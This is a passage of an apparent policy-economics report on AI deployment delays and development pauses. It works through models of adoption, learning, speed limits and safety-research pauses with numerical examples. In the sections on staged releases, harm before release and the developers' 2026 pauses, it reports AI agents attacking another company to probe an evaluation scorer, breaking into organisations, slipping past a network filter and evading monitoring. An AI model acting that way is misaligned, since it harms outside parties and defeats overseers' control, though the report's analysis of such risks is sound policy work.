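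Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20% probability of disaster, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because they also count lesser harms. If a disaster is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors using the new technology then cannot switch back to the old one, and damages range from one to five times a sector's output. The discount rate is 4%, the old technology improves by 2% a year, and the two technologies are equally good at the start. Under these assumptions, full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%.

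Putting these numbers into the two formulas gives the whole path:

| Years without disaster | Probability of disaster | Sectors that should have adopted, 2.6% growth | Same, 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 13.2% | 0% | under 1% |
| 20 | 8.4% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5.3% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3.3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2.0% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1.2% | 100% | 100% |

A better technology should spread more slowly because its damage grows along with it and, in a sector stuck with it, never ends. Take a sector whose damage is twice its output, so its net loss equals its output. At 2.6% growth and a 4% discount rate, the present value of that loss is 1/(0.04 − 0.026), or about 71 times the current year's loss. At 3.8% growth, it is 500 times. A few years' delay sacrifices little compared with the value of a future that is growing almost as fast as people discount it. Faster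 growth does bring the first adopters forward, from about year 18 to year 9, because the new technology gets ahead of the old one sooner, but the more dangerous sectors have to wait longer.

The result depends on the assumption that damage grows as fast as capability. In an earlier version of the paper, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) also modeled damages that stay fixed as the technology improves. Faster growth then speeds up adoption, and adoption is much quicker overall. Faster growth also speeds up adoption in sectors whose damages are smaller than the new technology's output. Acemoglu and Lensman consider growing damages more realistic for AI, since a model that writes better can also spread disinformation better. That is plausible, but the 500-fold multiplier also requires that nobody find a remedy for centuries.

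Some of the slowness comes from the technologies starting out equally good, rather than from learning. No sector would gain by switching in year 0, whatever the risk. If the new technology were 50% better from the start, about 12% of sectors should adopt it immediately, and all of them within about 29 years at the lower growth rate.

### Taxes and sandboxes in the model

Private firms adopt too early because each considers only the damage it bears. In one of Acemoglu and Lensman's examples, a firm bears the square root of the damage to society. At the lower growth rate, every firm then adopts within about 30 years instead of 43, and at the higher rate, within about 40 instead of 59.

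A separate tax for each sector, equal to the expected damage its firms ignore, would correct this. Even as people become more confident, the tax falls to zero in the long run only if *λ* is greater than *g*_N, so that the perceived risk of a disaster falls faster than the potential damage grows. If a disaster took 50 years to arrive on average, the tax would rise for ever even at the lower growth rate.

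Setting a different tax for every sector takes a lot of information, but a uniform tax can fail badly. Suppose that social media companies would cause damage of five times their output and bear only a fifth of it, while hospitals would cause damage of three times their output and bear all of it. At the lower growth rate, hospitals should adopt in about year 35 and social media companies in about year 43. Without regulation, hospitals adopt on time, but social media companies adopt in year 18. A uniform tax delays both but cannot change their order, because the firms that would bear the least damage always adopt first. If the tax delays social media companies until year 43, hospitals wait even longer. A uniform tax achieves the best outcome only if the sectors that would cause the most damage to society are also the ones whose firms would bear the most damage themselves.

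Acemoglu and Lensman therefore consider a rule that lets the less harmful sectors choose freely and bans the new technology in the others until a set date. They call this a regulatory sandbox, although it involves no trial. In the example, hospitals could use the technology whenever they chose, but social media companies could not use it until year 43. This is exactly the best outcome.

They prove that if every firm bears less than the full damage it causes, some sandbox of this kind is better than no regulation. When the first firm in a restricted sector would choose to adopt, it expects to break even. Society bears more of the damage than the firm does, so adoption at that point is an expected loss for society, and extending the ban slightly prevents it. A much longer ban could still do more harm than good. The theorem shows that a good cut-off and date exist, but to find them, officials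 need at least a rough idea of which sectors are most dangerous.

### How much a year of waiting teaches

The same model gives little support to a short delay. After one year without a disaster, the probability that one is coming is

0.2·e^(−0.05) / (0.2·e^(−0.05) + 0.8),

or about 19.2%, down from 20%. A regulator who would have refused a release at 20% will almost always refuse it at 19.2% too.

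We can learn much more in a year if harm shows up quickly. If a coming disaster took one year to arrive on average, a single quiet year would lower the probability from 20% to 8.4%, a drop that takes twenty quiet years in the original calibration. A one-year delay can therefore make sense for harms that testers or early users would notice within months, such as exploitable security flaws. It makes much less sense for slow harms such as a gradual loss of skills.

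For misalignment, a quiet period may be almost no evidence of safety, because a dangerous system that behaves well until it can do serious damage will produce the same quiet years as a safe one. Years without trouble from weak systems are also little evidence that strong ones are safe. But the model assumes that the disaster arrives at the same rate however capable the technology has become.

In the model, society also learns about the danger at the same speed however many people use the technology. At the lower growth rate, the probability of disaster falls from 20% to about 9% over 18 years in which no sector uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this assumption by arguing that people can recognise many misuses without widespread adoption, but they acknowledge that early use might speed up learning or add to the danger.

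### Learning through use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes the opposite, that harm comes to light only when people use AI. Economic Policy's summary of the paper, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, gives misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as examples. A laboratory can't easily test how millions of pupils will respond to having a model, even though it can test what the model writes.

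The model has two periods. In the first, a share *x* of the economy adopts AI, which brings a benefit of *b* per unit. With probability *μ* it also causes damage of *d*, which is greater than *b*. If AI is harmful, regulators find out by the end of the first period with probability *x*. If they have found nothing, their estimate falls to

*μ*(1 − *x*) / [*μ*(1 − *x*) + 1 − *μ*].

With no adoption the estimate stays at *μ*, however long they wait.

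Suppose regulators can reverse adoption. Full adoption in the first period brings *b* − *μd* on average and shows for certain whether AI is harmful. Regulators continue only if it is not, so the second period brings (1 − *μ*)*b*, multiplied by a discount factor *β*. Immediate full adoption is therefore worthwhile if

*μ* < (1 + *β*)*b* / (*d* + *βb*).

(The January 2024 manuscript prints a minus sign in the denominator, but its own algebra gives a plus.)

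If a regulator can learn from use, the chance to learn is a reason to deploy AI sooner. With *b* at 1, *d* at 4 and *β* at 0.9, a regulator who could learn nothing would allow AI only if the probability of harm were below 25%, but one who learns from use should allow it up to about 39%. At 30%, for example, society expects to lose 0.2 in the first period and gain 0.63 in the second.

If adoption is irreversible, the two motives pull against each other. At a probability of 20%, a regulator who could learn nothing would allow full adoption. With learning, the best first-period share is about 69%, which leaves part of the economy free to stay out if harm appears. At 27%, a regulator who could learn nothing would allow no adoption, but with learning the best share is about 45%. Gans also works out what happens when learning takes place in a laboratory, at a rate that doesn't depend on use:

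| | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Learning through use | More early adoption | Less if the regulator starts out optimistic, more or unchanged if pessimistic |
| Learning in the laboratory | No change | Less if optimistic, no change if pessimistic |

Here, "optimistic" means that the expected benefit of AI exceeds its expected damage even before any learning.

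Disagreements about delay may be about where the evidence comes from. In the newspaper article *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause in development. That fits the case in his model where adoption is irreversible. When adoption is reversible, the best choice in the model is full adoption or none, because the chance of detecting harm rises only in proportion to the number of users. Small trials look better if the first few users provide the most evidence.

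Guerreiro and colleagues make that assumption in their model of trials. Suppose, for example, that a million users are enough to reveal the risks for certain, and that the chance of learning rises with the square root of the number of users. A trial with 10,000 users then has a 10% chance of revealing the risks, and a trial with 250,000 has a 50% chance. Guerreiro and colleagues find that an unregulated developer would choose too large a trial, because it ignores the harm to people outside the trial.

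The main weakness of learning through use is that the harm it reveals has already happened. In Gans's model, the regulator can live through a bad first period and do better in the second. That is realistic for school essays written by AI, and perhaps for most fraud, but not for an engineered pandemic or a system that copies itself out of its operator's reach. In such cases the regulator would learn that AI was harmful too late for the knowledge to be of much use.

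Whether a deployment can be reversed also depends on how the developer releases the model. A company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off for everyone within hours, though customers who have reorganised their work around it will suffer, but it cannot recall weights it has published. The case for waiting is therefore much stronger for published weights than for the same model offered as a paid service.

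### Adaptive speed limits

People learn about most technologies both by using them and as time passes. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) puts both kinds of learning into one model. A developer chooses a scale for its technology in each period and can never reduce it. The technology is either good, so that a larger scale is better for society, or bad, so that a larger scale is worse. People may learn more about which it is when the developer raises the scale, or when the scale stays constant while time passes. The two kinds of learning may depend on each other, as when a side effect appears only after enough people have used a product for long enough.

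An adaptive speed limit is a ceiling on scale for each period. The developer pays nothing below the ceiling and may not exceed it. The ceiling never falls, and how far it rises depends on what the regulator has learned by then. To set the ceiling, the regulator works out how it would scale up the technology if it were in charge and had only its own information.

Suppose a good technology brings a yearly gain of 1 per unit of scale, and a bad one causes a yearly loss of 0.2 times the square of the scale. There is a 20% chance that the technology is bad, everyone will know which it is after a year, and the second year counts for 0.9 as much as the first. If the regulator could reduce the scale later, the best scale for the first year would be 10. Because it can't, the best scale, and therefore the speed limit, is about 5.3. The limit then rises to the largest useful scale if the technology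 proves good, and stays at 5.3 if it proves bad.

Now suppose the developer bears only half of any loss. With no limit it would choose a scale of about 10.5, so the limit binds. But if its own tests raise the estimated probability of harm to 50%, it will stop at about 2.6, even though the regulator doesn't know about the tests and hasn't ordered it to stop. Society would have preferred 1.3, but it still breaks even on the first-year scale, whereas at 5.3 it would have expected to lose about 2.6.

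The first of the paper's two theorems generalises this to a regulator that may not know how the developer learns, or how far the developer's interests differ from society's. The adaptive speed limit gives the best guaranteed result over all the possibilities the model allows, and that result is at least as good as what the regulator could achieve by controlling the technology directly with its own information. As in Koh and Sanguanmoo's earlier *Robust Technology Regulation*, an eager developer holds back only for a reason that society shares. Here the reason may be bad news, or the wish to stay small in case bad news arrives.

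The other theorem concerns whether the regulator will stick to its policy. Legislatures and company boards can rarely bind themselves for years ahead. A rule announced today may look unattractive in two years, and a developer that foresees this can act to influence the next rule. If the number of possible scales is finite, the adaptive speed limit is the only robust policy that the regulator never has reason to abandon for a better one.

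These results rest on the strong assumptions that there is only one developer, that it knows at least as much as the regulator, and that it is never more cautious than society. They also assume that the regulator can see the scale and enforce the ceiling, though the earlier discussion of compute and capability suggests that neither is a very reliable measure of scale. The theorems support this form of rule but don't determine the level of the limit, which depends on the regulator's starting estimate of the danger. Two officials who disagree about that estimate will set quite different limits for the same system.

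Koh and Sanguanmoo themselves doubt that governments need to act yet. They judge in hindsight that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature, because more powerful systems had caused no significant harm and people had learned a great deal from them. The current version of their paper is dated 2 June 2026, about six weeks before agents being tested at OpenAI attacked another company.

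### Staged releases in 2026

Regulators in other fields already use limited trials. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced sandboxes for financial products in 2015, and Guerreiro and colleagues report that more than 50 regulators have since adopted the approach. The United States and Germany run similar programmes for self-driving vehicles. Officials watch while a company serves a limited number of customers or drives its vehicles in controlled conditions.

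AI developers have begun to stage releases voluntarily. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos Preview model. Guerreiro and colleagues say it was meant to gather information about risks before wider deployment. They recall that when they first presented their paper, people often doubted that a company would hold back a product for that reason.

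OpenAI staged the release of GPT-6 Astra by function. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, according to the company's launch announcement. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber functions. This approach resembles Acemoglu and Lensman's sandbox, which allows free use where the likely damage is low and temporarily bans use where it is high. Glasswing is closer to Guerreiro and colleagues' trial.

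A restricted release can reveal common problems but usually misses rare ones. Suppose one user in 10,000 causes a serious incident in any given month. A trial with 100 users over three months has about a 3% chance of producing even one incident, whereas a release to ten million people would produce about a thousand a month. Trial users are also unlikely to be typical. Security professionals can show how useful a model is for defence and report its faults, but they will not show what criminals would do with it.

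Voluntary staging also lets the company decide when to widen access, even though it profits from doing so. Guerreiro and colleagues show why a tax would not fix this. A developer that is more optimistic than the regulator expects to pay little for future damage, so the prospect of paying doesn't deter it enough. A regulator that knew how optimistic each developer was could adjust the tax, but developers would then pretend to be pessimistic to pay less. If the regulator decides when to widen access after seeing the results of the trial, it does not need to know what the developer believes.

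That solution assumes the regulator sees the results. A company that runs its own trial can choose which results to publish, and outsiders may learn only that it decided to go ahead. A staged release is worth much more to the public if its terms specify in advance what the company will measure, who will see the results and what would stop the next stage.

### Harm before release

Delaying a release does not protect anyone from harm caused by the developer's own operations. The attack on Hugging Face described earlier took place during a test, between 11 and 13 July 2026, and did not depend on any customer having access to the agents involved. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. In its investigation, METR counted more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on their unsanctioned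 board, and concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

The economic models mostly leave out harm that occurs before deployment. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a technology that no sector has adopted does no damage. In Gans's model, learning in the laboratory has no downside except the time it takes. OpenAI did use information from the July incident to strengthen its barriers, so it learned from laboratory work without a release. But a company that was not part of the experiment bore some of the harm.

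A longer delay may increase this kind of harm if the developer fills the time with more tests. Suppose a model would cause expected harm of $100 million a month in public use and causes $20 million a month in the developer's own tests. If the developer doubles its testing during the delay, the delay prevents $100 million of harm a month but adds $20 million, for a net reduction of $80 million. The net effect could be much worse if the system is very capable and weakly isolated.

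Koh and Sanguanmoo define scale broadly enough that it can cover development as well as deployment. A speed limit could therefore restrict how many agents a developer runs at once in a test, or what those agents can access, before anyone considers a public release. A regulator that orders more testing before release should probably require good containment before that testing begins.

### Preparing to regulate without restricting yet

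A government that doubts any delay is justified today may still worry that it will be unable to impose one when the need arises. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI propose that governments avoid heavy restrictions for now while building the ability to regulate later. They expect that AI could bring changes on the scale of the Industrial Revolution within about ten years and that its benefits will probably outweigh its risks. They also think that governments will eventually have to regulate AI, and that the necessary institutions take too long to build for governments to wait until the dangers are obvious.

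The measures Winter and Bullock propose are mostly about information and legal powers. Developers would report on their most capable systems, and the law would protect employees who tell officials about risks to public safety. Allied governments would share what they learn. Officials could update legal definitions without waiting for a new statute, and they would build the capacity to test models before deployment and publish voluntary standards for protecting model weights. Winter and Bullock say that the burden on companies would be negligible and that taxpayers would bear most of the cost. That seems right for whistleblower protection, but less obviously right for mandatory testing before deployment, which they also include, because requiring a test first delays deployment for a short time.

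The programme is cheap insurance if restrictions may be needed later. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a restriction will become necessary, that an unprepared government would take two years longer to impose it, and that each year of delay would cause $10 billion of avoidable harm. Being prepared is then worth $4 billion on average, many times the budget of a regulatory agency. These figures are invented, but the conclusion holds even if they change a lot.

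Preparation can also reduce the need to wait. In Acemoglu and Lensman's condition, early adoption is dangerous because sectors get stuck. If better planning cut the share of stuck sectors from a half to a quarter, full adoption at the lower growth rate would be justified after about 33 years instead of 43. Gans suggests doing this by funding several different AI designs, so that regulators have something safer to switch to. He cites nuclear power, where military requirements shaped the early choice of reactors and safer or more efficient designs lost out.

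Preparation can't protect against harm that is both sudden and irreversible. Winter and Bullock's approach keeps the government's options open, whereas a delay lets society still choose not to have the technology at all. Even an agency with excellent information and flexible powers can't help if the first clear sign of danger is the catastrophe itself. If there are less dramatic signs beforehand, the agency has to be willing to act on them. Koh and Sanguanmoo, who think it may be too early for restrictions, add that governments may fail to act even when action is warranted.

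## Pausing development in order to do safety research

A development pause stops work on stronger systems, which a deployment delay does not. Stopping that work is not enough to make anyone safer, because existing systems stay in use during the pause and developers still have to build the stronger ones afterwards. Whether the total risk falls depends mostly on what people learn during the pause.

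### State hazard and step hazard

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished two sources of danger. State hazard comes from the existence of a system of a given ability, and it builds up for as long as the system exists. Step hazard comes from advancing to a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet. It depends on how far developers advance and, in the simplest version, not on how fast.

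Hazard is the chance per month of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. Over time, hazards add up to a cumulative hazard *H*, and the probability of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). Suppose that developers take ten steps towards a much stronger system. Each step adds 0.02 to *H* (the step hazard), and existing systems add 0.01 a month (the state hazard). If the steps take ten months, *H* is 0.3 and the probability of catastrophe is 26%. If they take twenty months, *H* is 0.4 and the probability is 33%. The slower schedule raises the total risk because it adds ten months of state hazard and leaves the step hazard unchanged. But if researchers use the extra time to halve both hazards, the probability falls to 18%.

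*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) applies similar reasoning to technology as a whole. (It calls step hazard "transition risk". Goff (2025) explains that this risk disappears once the new technology is established.) Faster development shortens the time that people spend at each dangerous level of technology. It also makes them richer sooner, and richer societies are willing to give up more for safety. Speeding up every sector equally therefore tends to lower the chance that a catastrophe ever happens, even if it raises the risk in the short run. The December 2025 version concludes that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

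That is a good argument against general stagnation, but a much weaker one against a pause that stops the most dangerous research and moves the resources into protection, because such a pause does not affect every sector equally.

### When a month's pause pays

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, adds safety research to this accounting. The paper is a November 2026 preprint by an economist at Texas A&M University, and its numbers are assumptions rather than estimates. The most important ones are judgments from *How to pace the US frontier*, which the AI Futures Project's forecasters offered in August 2026 "for the sake of example" and described as highly uncertain. Gan chose most of the others for illustration.

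The model covers the period between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that outperforms top human experts at virtually every intellectual task. If development proceeds at full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% probability of catastrophe, defined as an irreversible loss of human control. Gan assumes that an AI which outperforms experts and is still under control could help to align its successors, so the model counts no hazard after the period ends.

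A laboratory divides its computing among customers, capability research and safety research. At full speed the shares are 45%, 50% and 5%, and the total doubles every six months. Capability research raises the system's capability *F* from 0 to 1. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge *S*, which protects against the dangers of every later system. The hazard at any moment is

*λ* = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*)·(d*F*/d*t*)]·e^(−*S*).

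Here *h*(*F*) is the monthly state hazard of a system with capability *F*, and *k*(*F*) is the step hazard per unit of capability gained. Multiplying *k*(*F*) by the pace of progress gives the monthly step hazard. Adding 0.69 to *S* halves both hazards. Safety productivity is the amount that a month of research adds to *S*, which nobody has measured.

Suppose the laboratory pauses for a month and then continues exactly as it would have done. The pause adds an amount *m* to its knowledge, which removes roughly that fraction of the cumulative hazard still ahead, *A*. Meanwhile the existing system causes a hazard of *w* a month. The pause lowers the total risk if

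*m*·*A* > *w*.

At the start of Gan's scenario, *m* is 0.086, *A* is 1.386 (a 75% probability of catastrophe) and *w* is 0.00235, so a month's pause removes about fifty times as much hazard as it adds. A twelve-month pause cuts the later hazard from 1.386 to 0.493 and adds 0.018 while the laboratory waits. The total, 0.511, corresponds to a 40% probability of catastrophe.

The fall from 75% to 40% is an input, because Gan chose *m* to produce it. The AI Futures Project had given 40% as the risk that might remain if outside assessors judged each company's risk and the government capped it. Gan also assumes that this regime is equivalent to a year's pause at the start with no growth in computing power. In a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan varies this judgment and gets values of *m* from 0.060 to 0.117. By the same arithmetic, the risk left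 after the pause would be about 50% at the lower value and 30% at the higher.

The assumptions do imply that an early pause is worth more than a late one, and that a pause after month 15.9 raises the total risk. Gan's formulas imply that about two thirds of the hazard is still ahead at that point. But the existing system has become so dangerous that keeping it for another month adds about 0.08 to the cumulative hazard, as much as a month of research would remove. A government that waits until a system is obviously dangerous may therefore pause too late.

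A pause helps until month 16.7 if the laboratory moves its computing power from capability research to safety research. If it uses all its computing power to serve customers instead, it learns more slowly, and a pause helps only until month 14.8.

It also depends on the assumption that the laboratory can make the existing system less dangerous only through research. In the model, *h* depends only on capability, so a system that millions of people use is as dangerous as one the laboratory has switched off. In reality, withdrawing the system would probably lower *w* and make a late pause more useful.

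The rule does not depend on the overall level of risk. If every hazard were a tenth as large, *A* and *w* would both shrink tenfold, and with the same *m* a pause would help until the same month. Someone who puts the risk at 10% instead of 75% can therefore accept the rule, although each month of pause would then reduce the risk by much less and might not outweigh the drawbacks.

### The AI Futures Project's options

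The AI Futures Project proposes four ways for the US government to slow its leading developers. Its figures are examples.

| Option | What the rule requires | What auditors would check |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All computing serves outside customers | That none of it improves models |
| Minimum shares | At least 70% of computing for customers and 25% for safety research | How companies use their computing, and whether they publish the safety work |
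| Older models for research | Only models that finished training at least nine months ago may help with AI research | Which models do the research |
| Risk limit | Each company may cause less than 1% existential risk a month | The risk itself, as outside assessors with employee-level access judge it |

The AI Futures Project would start with the simple pause and move towards the risk limit, which it considers best if competent people run it. The simple pause leaves out safety research because officials would struggle to tell it from capability research, and much work mixes the two. In Gan's model, a laboratory under the simple pause gives all its computing to customers and learns at half its usual speed, from things like watching its models in use. If it moves its capability research into safety instead, it learns 2.16 times as fast as usual, more than four times the speed under the simple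 pause.

To discourage companies from using the time to improve their models, the AI Futures Project would require them to publish nearly all the work that counts towards the minimum safety share. A company that improved its models this way would pay for the research and share the results with its competitors. But publication may make the safety research less relevant, because companies will not want to test their secret production methods in work that everyone can read. The AI Futures Project would therefore begin with a share of about 5% and raise it if the research turned out well.

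Officials can predict how much fixed shares will slow development, but the effect on risk depends on how productive safety research is. In Gan's version of the minimum shares, development takes 30 months instead of 18. If safety research achieves nothing, this delay raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because people live longer with dangerous systems. Under the same assumption, requiring older models for research raises it by 16.8 points, because that rule causes most of its delay near the end of development, when state hazard is highest.

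The AI Futures Project also objects that fixed shares slow progress mostly at low levels of capability. It would rather have the extra time later, when more capable systems can help with safety research. Gan's results support this preference only if that research is productive enough to outweigh the hazard of waiting.

### Promising both a risk ceiling and a deadline

Unlike fixed shares, a risk limit holds the hazard down and lets the delay grow as long as necessary. A government worried about foreign rivals may not accept an open-ended delay, so Gan asks when the government can guarantee both a ceiling on monthly risk and a deadline. In the scenario, the ceiling is 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6% each, and no level of capability may arrive more than a year later than it would have at full speed.

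Without any safety knowledge, the final system's state hazard would be 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. To bring it down to the ceiling, researchers need a stock of knowledge of ln 57, or about 4.05. Research has diminishing returns (twenty times the computing produces only 2.74 times the learning), so even if all computing goes into safety research, they can add only 0.236 a month at the fitted productivity. They therefore need at least 17.2 months. The deadline allows 30, the original 18 plus a year. No rule can meet both the ceiling and the deadline unless safety productivity is at least 17.2/30, or 0.57, of the fitted value.

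This minimum is not achievable, because it assumes that the laboratory spends every month on safety and also develops its system. Gan also describes a workable policy, in which the laboratory does only safety research for a year and then develops its system at the original pace, exactly a year late. Because its computing has quadrupled by then, the same amount of capability research takes an eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest can go into safety.

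The policy keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. At 0.69, it leaves an 8% probability of catastrophe. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan's results do not show whether any policy would succeed. If the true figure were 0.70, about the low end of the companion paper's range, it would exceed the threshold by only 0.01.

The ceiling alone does not keep the total probability of catastrophe down to 8%. A hazard of 0.0492 every month for 30 months would produce a 77% probability, slightly more than at full speed. The policy does better because its hazard stays far below the ceiling until near the end. A monthly limit that sounds strict can therefore permit a very high total risk, and a limit on the total would be a clearer promise to the public.

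Under this policy, customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. They receive nothing for the first 30 months, but the laboratory's computing power grows so quickly that most of the five-year value comes later. A company without customers for two and a half years would need someone else to pay for its chips. Gan's model omits this funding problem because computing power in the model grows at the same rate under every rule.

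Better evidence about productivity would reduce the loss from providing the guarantee. If the government could rule out productivity below the fitted value, 7.5 months of learning would be enough. The laboratory could then keep serving customers with 39% of its computing during development, and the five-year loss would fall to 4.1%, though customers would still lose about half the value of the first two years.

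Pausing is more feasible if development would have taken 36 months even at full speed. The two productivity figures then fall to 0.50 and 0.59, since there is more time to learn. But the loss to customers rises from 13% to 43%, because they now wait 48 of the 60 months.

### The jump after the pause

A common objection is that a pause would be followed by a burst of progress. Companies would keep installing chips during the pause and could use them all at once when it ended. People call this unused capacity a compute overhang. The AI Futures Project adds that companies might stockpile training data before a pause, and that their engineers would keep finding ways to run models more cheaply.

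In Gan's model, the burst after a year's pause at the start lets a laboratory that returns to its usual shares cover in about 11 months what would otherwise have taken 18. The pause lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if nobody learns anything during it, because waiting adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard and passing more quickly through the dangerous later stages removes 0.201. If the pause begins after month 12.8, waiting adds more hazard than the faster passage removes, and the risk rises.

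The result assumes that step hazard does not increase with speed. If the monthly step hazard instead rose with the square of the pace, a laboratory that moved 1.6 times as fast would face 1.6 times the total step hazard. Faster progress could plausibly be more dangerous in this way, because people would have less time to notice a problem in one system before the next one arrived. Gan, citing Trammell and Aschenbrenner, acknowledges that a catch-up could add risk in that case.

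An overhang does harm only if developers are allowed to use it for capability research. In the policy with a year of learning, the laboratory spends the extra computing on safety and resumes at the old pace. This requires a rule that continues after the pause, such as a limit on the share of computing used for capability research or one of the speed limits described earlier. In 2023, opponents of a pause predicted that politicians would lift one abruptly, or whenever the public lost patience, rather than on a careful schedule. If they are right, a pause with no rule for how it ends is very risky, especially if it is long.

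### Whether the lessons carry over

Another objection from 2023 is that researchers learn to make AI safe by working with capable AI. Before 2020 they had no general-purpose system to study and relied heavily on theory, much of which proved of little use. A pause at the level of GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, would have left them studying a system that already did roughly what its users wanted. The objection is weaker at the end of 2026 because existing systems recognise tests, evade monitoring and break out of closed environments, so researchers would have plenty of misbehaviour to study during a pause. They still could not study problems that appear only in stronger systems.

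Stronger systems may also be better at safety research. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, describes a project in which Anthropic's models proposed and tested ideas on an open problem in AI safety. Given a similar five to seven days, the models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers improved it by 23%. This is one project, reported by Anthropic itself, and the score measures progress on a single problem, not a reduction in hazard. But if the pattern is general, a month of research may achieve more once systems are stronger.

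Gan compares a year's pause under different assumptions about both matters. During the pause, the computing from capability research goes into safety.

| Productivity of research at the end of the period | Early knowledge that still applies at the end | Best month to pause | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk with the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
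| Three times as high | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Same as at the start | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Delaying the pause noticeably reduces risk only if research becomes more productive and early knowledge also fades. Even then, starting the pause at the best time lowers the risk by just three percentage points compared with pausing at once. The loss of early knowledge has a much larger effect, doubling the remaining risk. If half of that knowledge fades, the policy that begins with a year of learning can also keep both promises only if research is more productive than the fitted value.

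A laboratory that waits for a better moment to pause could miss it. At full speed, the system covers the upper half of its capability range in about the last three months, which leaves little time to notice the right point and stop. At least on these numbers, the gain from good timing seems too small to justify that risk.

### What to do with the time

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but is writing in a personal capacity, makes the most thorough recent case for slowing down. He argues that making AI safe takes time, and that in some realistic scenarios humanity survives only if it gets more time. In his view, anyone who accepts that such scenarios are realistic and still opposes all restraint is in effect planning to die in them. He wants governments and companies to build the ability to slow down, even if they do not use it yet.

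Carlsmith weighs the harms of delay much as in the earlier break-even calculation for a year's delay. He counts the deaths of people now alive and the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from other causes, such as nuclear war, which he puts at about 0.1%. He concludes that a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on whose interests count. He expects the first few years of delay to meet that threshold easily, though perhaps not decades of delay. The year's pause that Gan assumes lowers the risk by 35 percentage points, so a pause one-thirtieth as effective would still be worthwhile by this standard.

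The same reasoning counts against some advocates of a pause. If a year of waiting has downsides, it makes no sense to demand a formal proof of safety before development resumes, or to keep waiting when research has stopped producing results. Carlsmith would prefer new restraints at each level of capability, with a realistic way for developers to qualify for the next level, rather than a single long pause followed by a return to racing.

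Yudkowsky and Soares want to use a pause to raise human intelligence, because they think today's researchers are not clever enough to solve the alignment problem. Carlsmith expects most methods of doing this to take more than a decade, which is longer than he thinks a pause could last. He favours using AI systems to do alignment research, since human researchers are scarce and slow. For this to work, researchers need access to capable systems and a great deal of computing power during the pause. The systems must also be safe enough to trust with the work, so the pause has to start before the alignment problem is at its worst.

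IFP starts from a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop the means to "pace" automated AI research. IFP considers the word vague and proposes a more exact meaning. Officials would identify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move computing and staff from that research into making AI safer, defending against its misuse, or spreading existing AI more widely.

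This would sacrifice less than a general pause, and IFP thinks capabilities might still improve much faster than they do today. But the uses it recommends do not all reduce risk equally. Serving more customers maintains revenue and spreads the benefits of AI, but in Gan's model developers learn far less from it than from safety research. A company free to choose would probably favour serving customers, so the incentives would have to reward safety work specifically.

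IFP leaves the thresholds open and asks the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to develop guidelines. It is also unsure how much, if at all, automation will speed up progress, and notes that as of August 2026, measurements by Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration. If progress does not accelerate, the sudden rise in danger at the end of Gan's scenario is less likely, and developers would have more time to learn between systems.

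### The developers' pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in 2026, each time after an incident or a warning sign. On 18 August, Axios reported, OpenAI said it had taken a two-week break from the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. The break came after its agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

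In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it halted cybersecurity evaluations by outside parties and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI's broadest pause came in September. On the 20th, according to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run got past a network filter and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI stopped that run. By the 25th it had said it would also pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them that involved tools. The wider pause lasted about a week, ending on 1 October.

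The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which Reuters reported on 28 September, was about release. Withholding the model protects the public from its failures in everyday use, but having it inside the company is still hazardous.

Unlike the pause in Gan's scenario, these pauses lasted weeks, and the companies used them mainly to repair barriers and review procedures. At the fitted productivity, two weeks of safety research at the usual share would remove about 4% of the later hazard. Better isolation may well have achieved a larger reduction for the existing systems, because it lowers their state hazard directly, but stronger systems may need different barriers.

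Neither company appears to have published a measurement of how much safer its pause made its models. OpenAI could have run the same alignment tests on the same model before and after the pause, and checked whether any improvement carried over to the next model. Such results from several pauses would be the first real evidence about safety productivity. Without them, regulators know how long each pause lasted and what the company says it did, but not how much the pause reduced risk.

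## Rivals, relocation and enforcement

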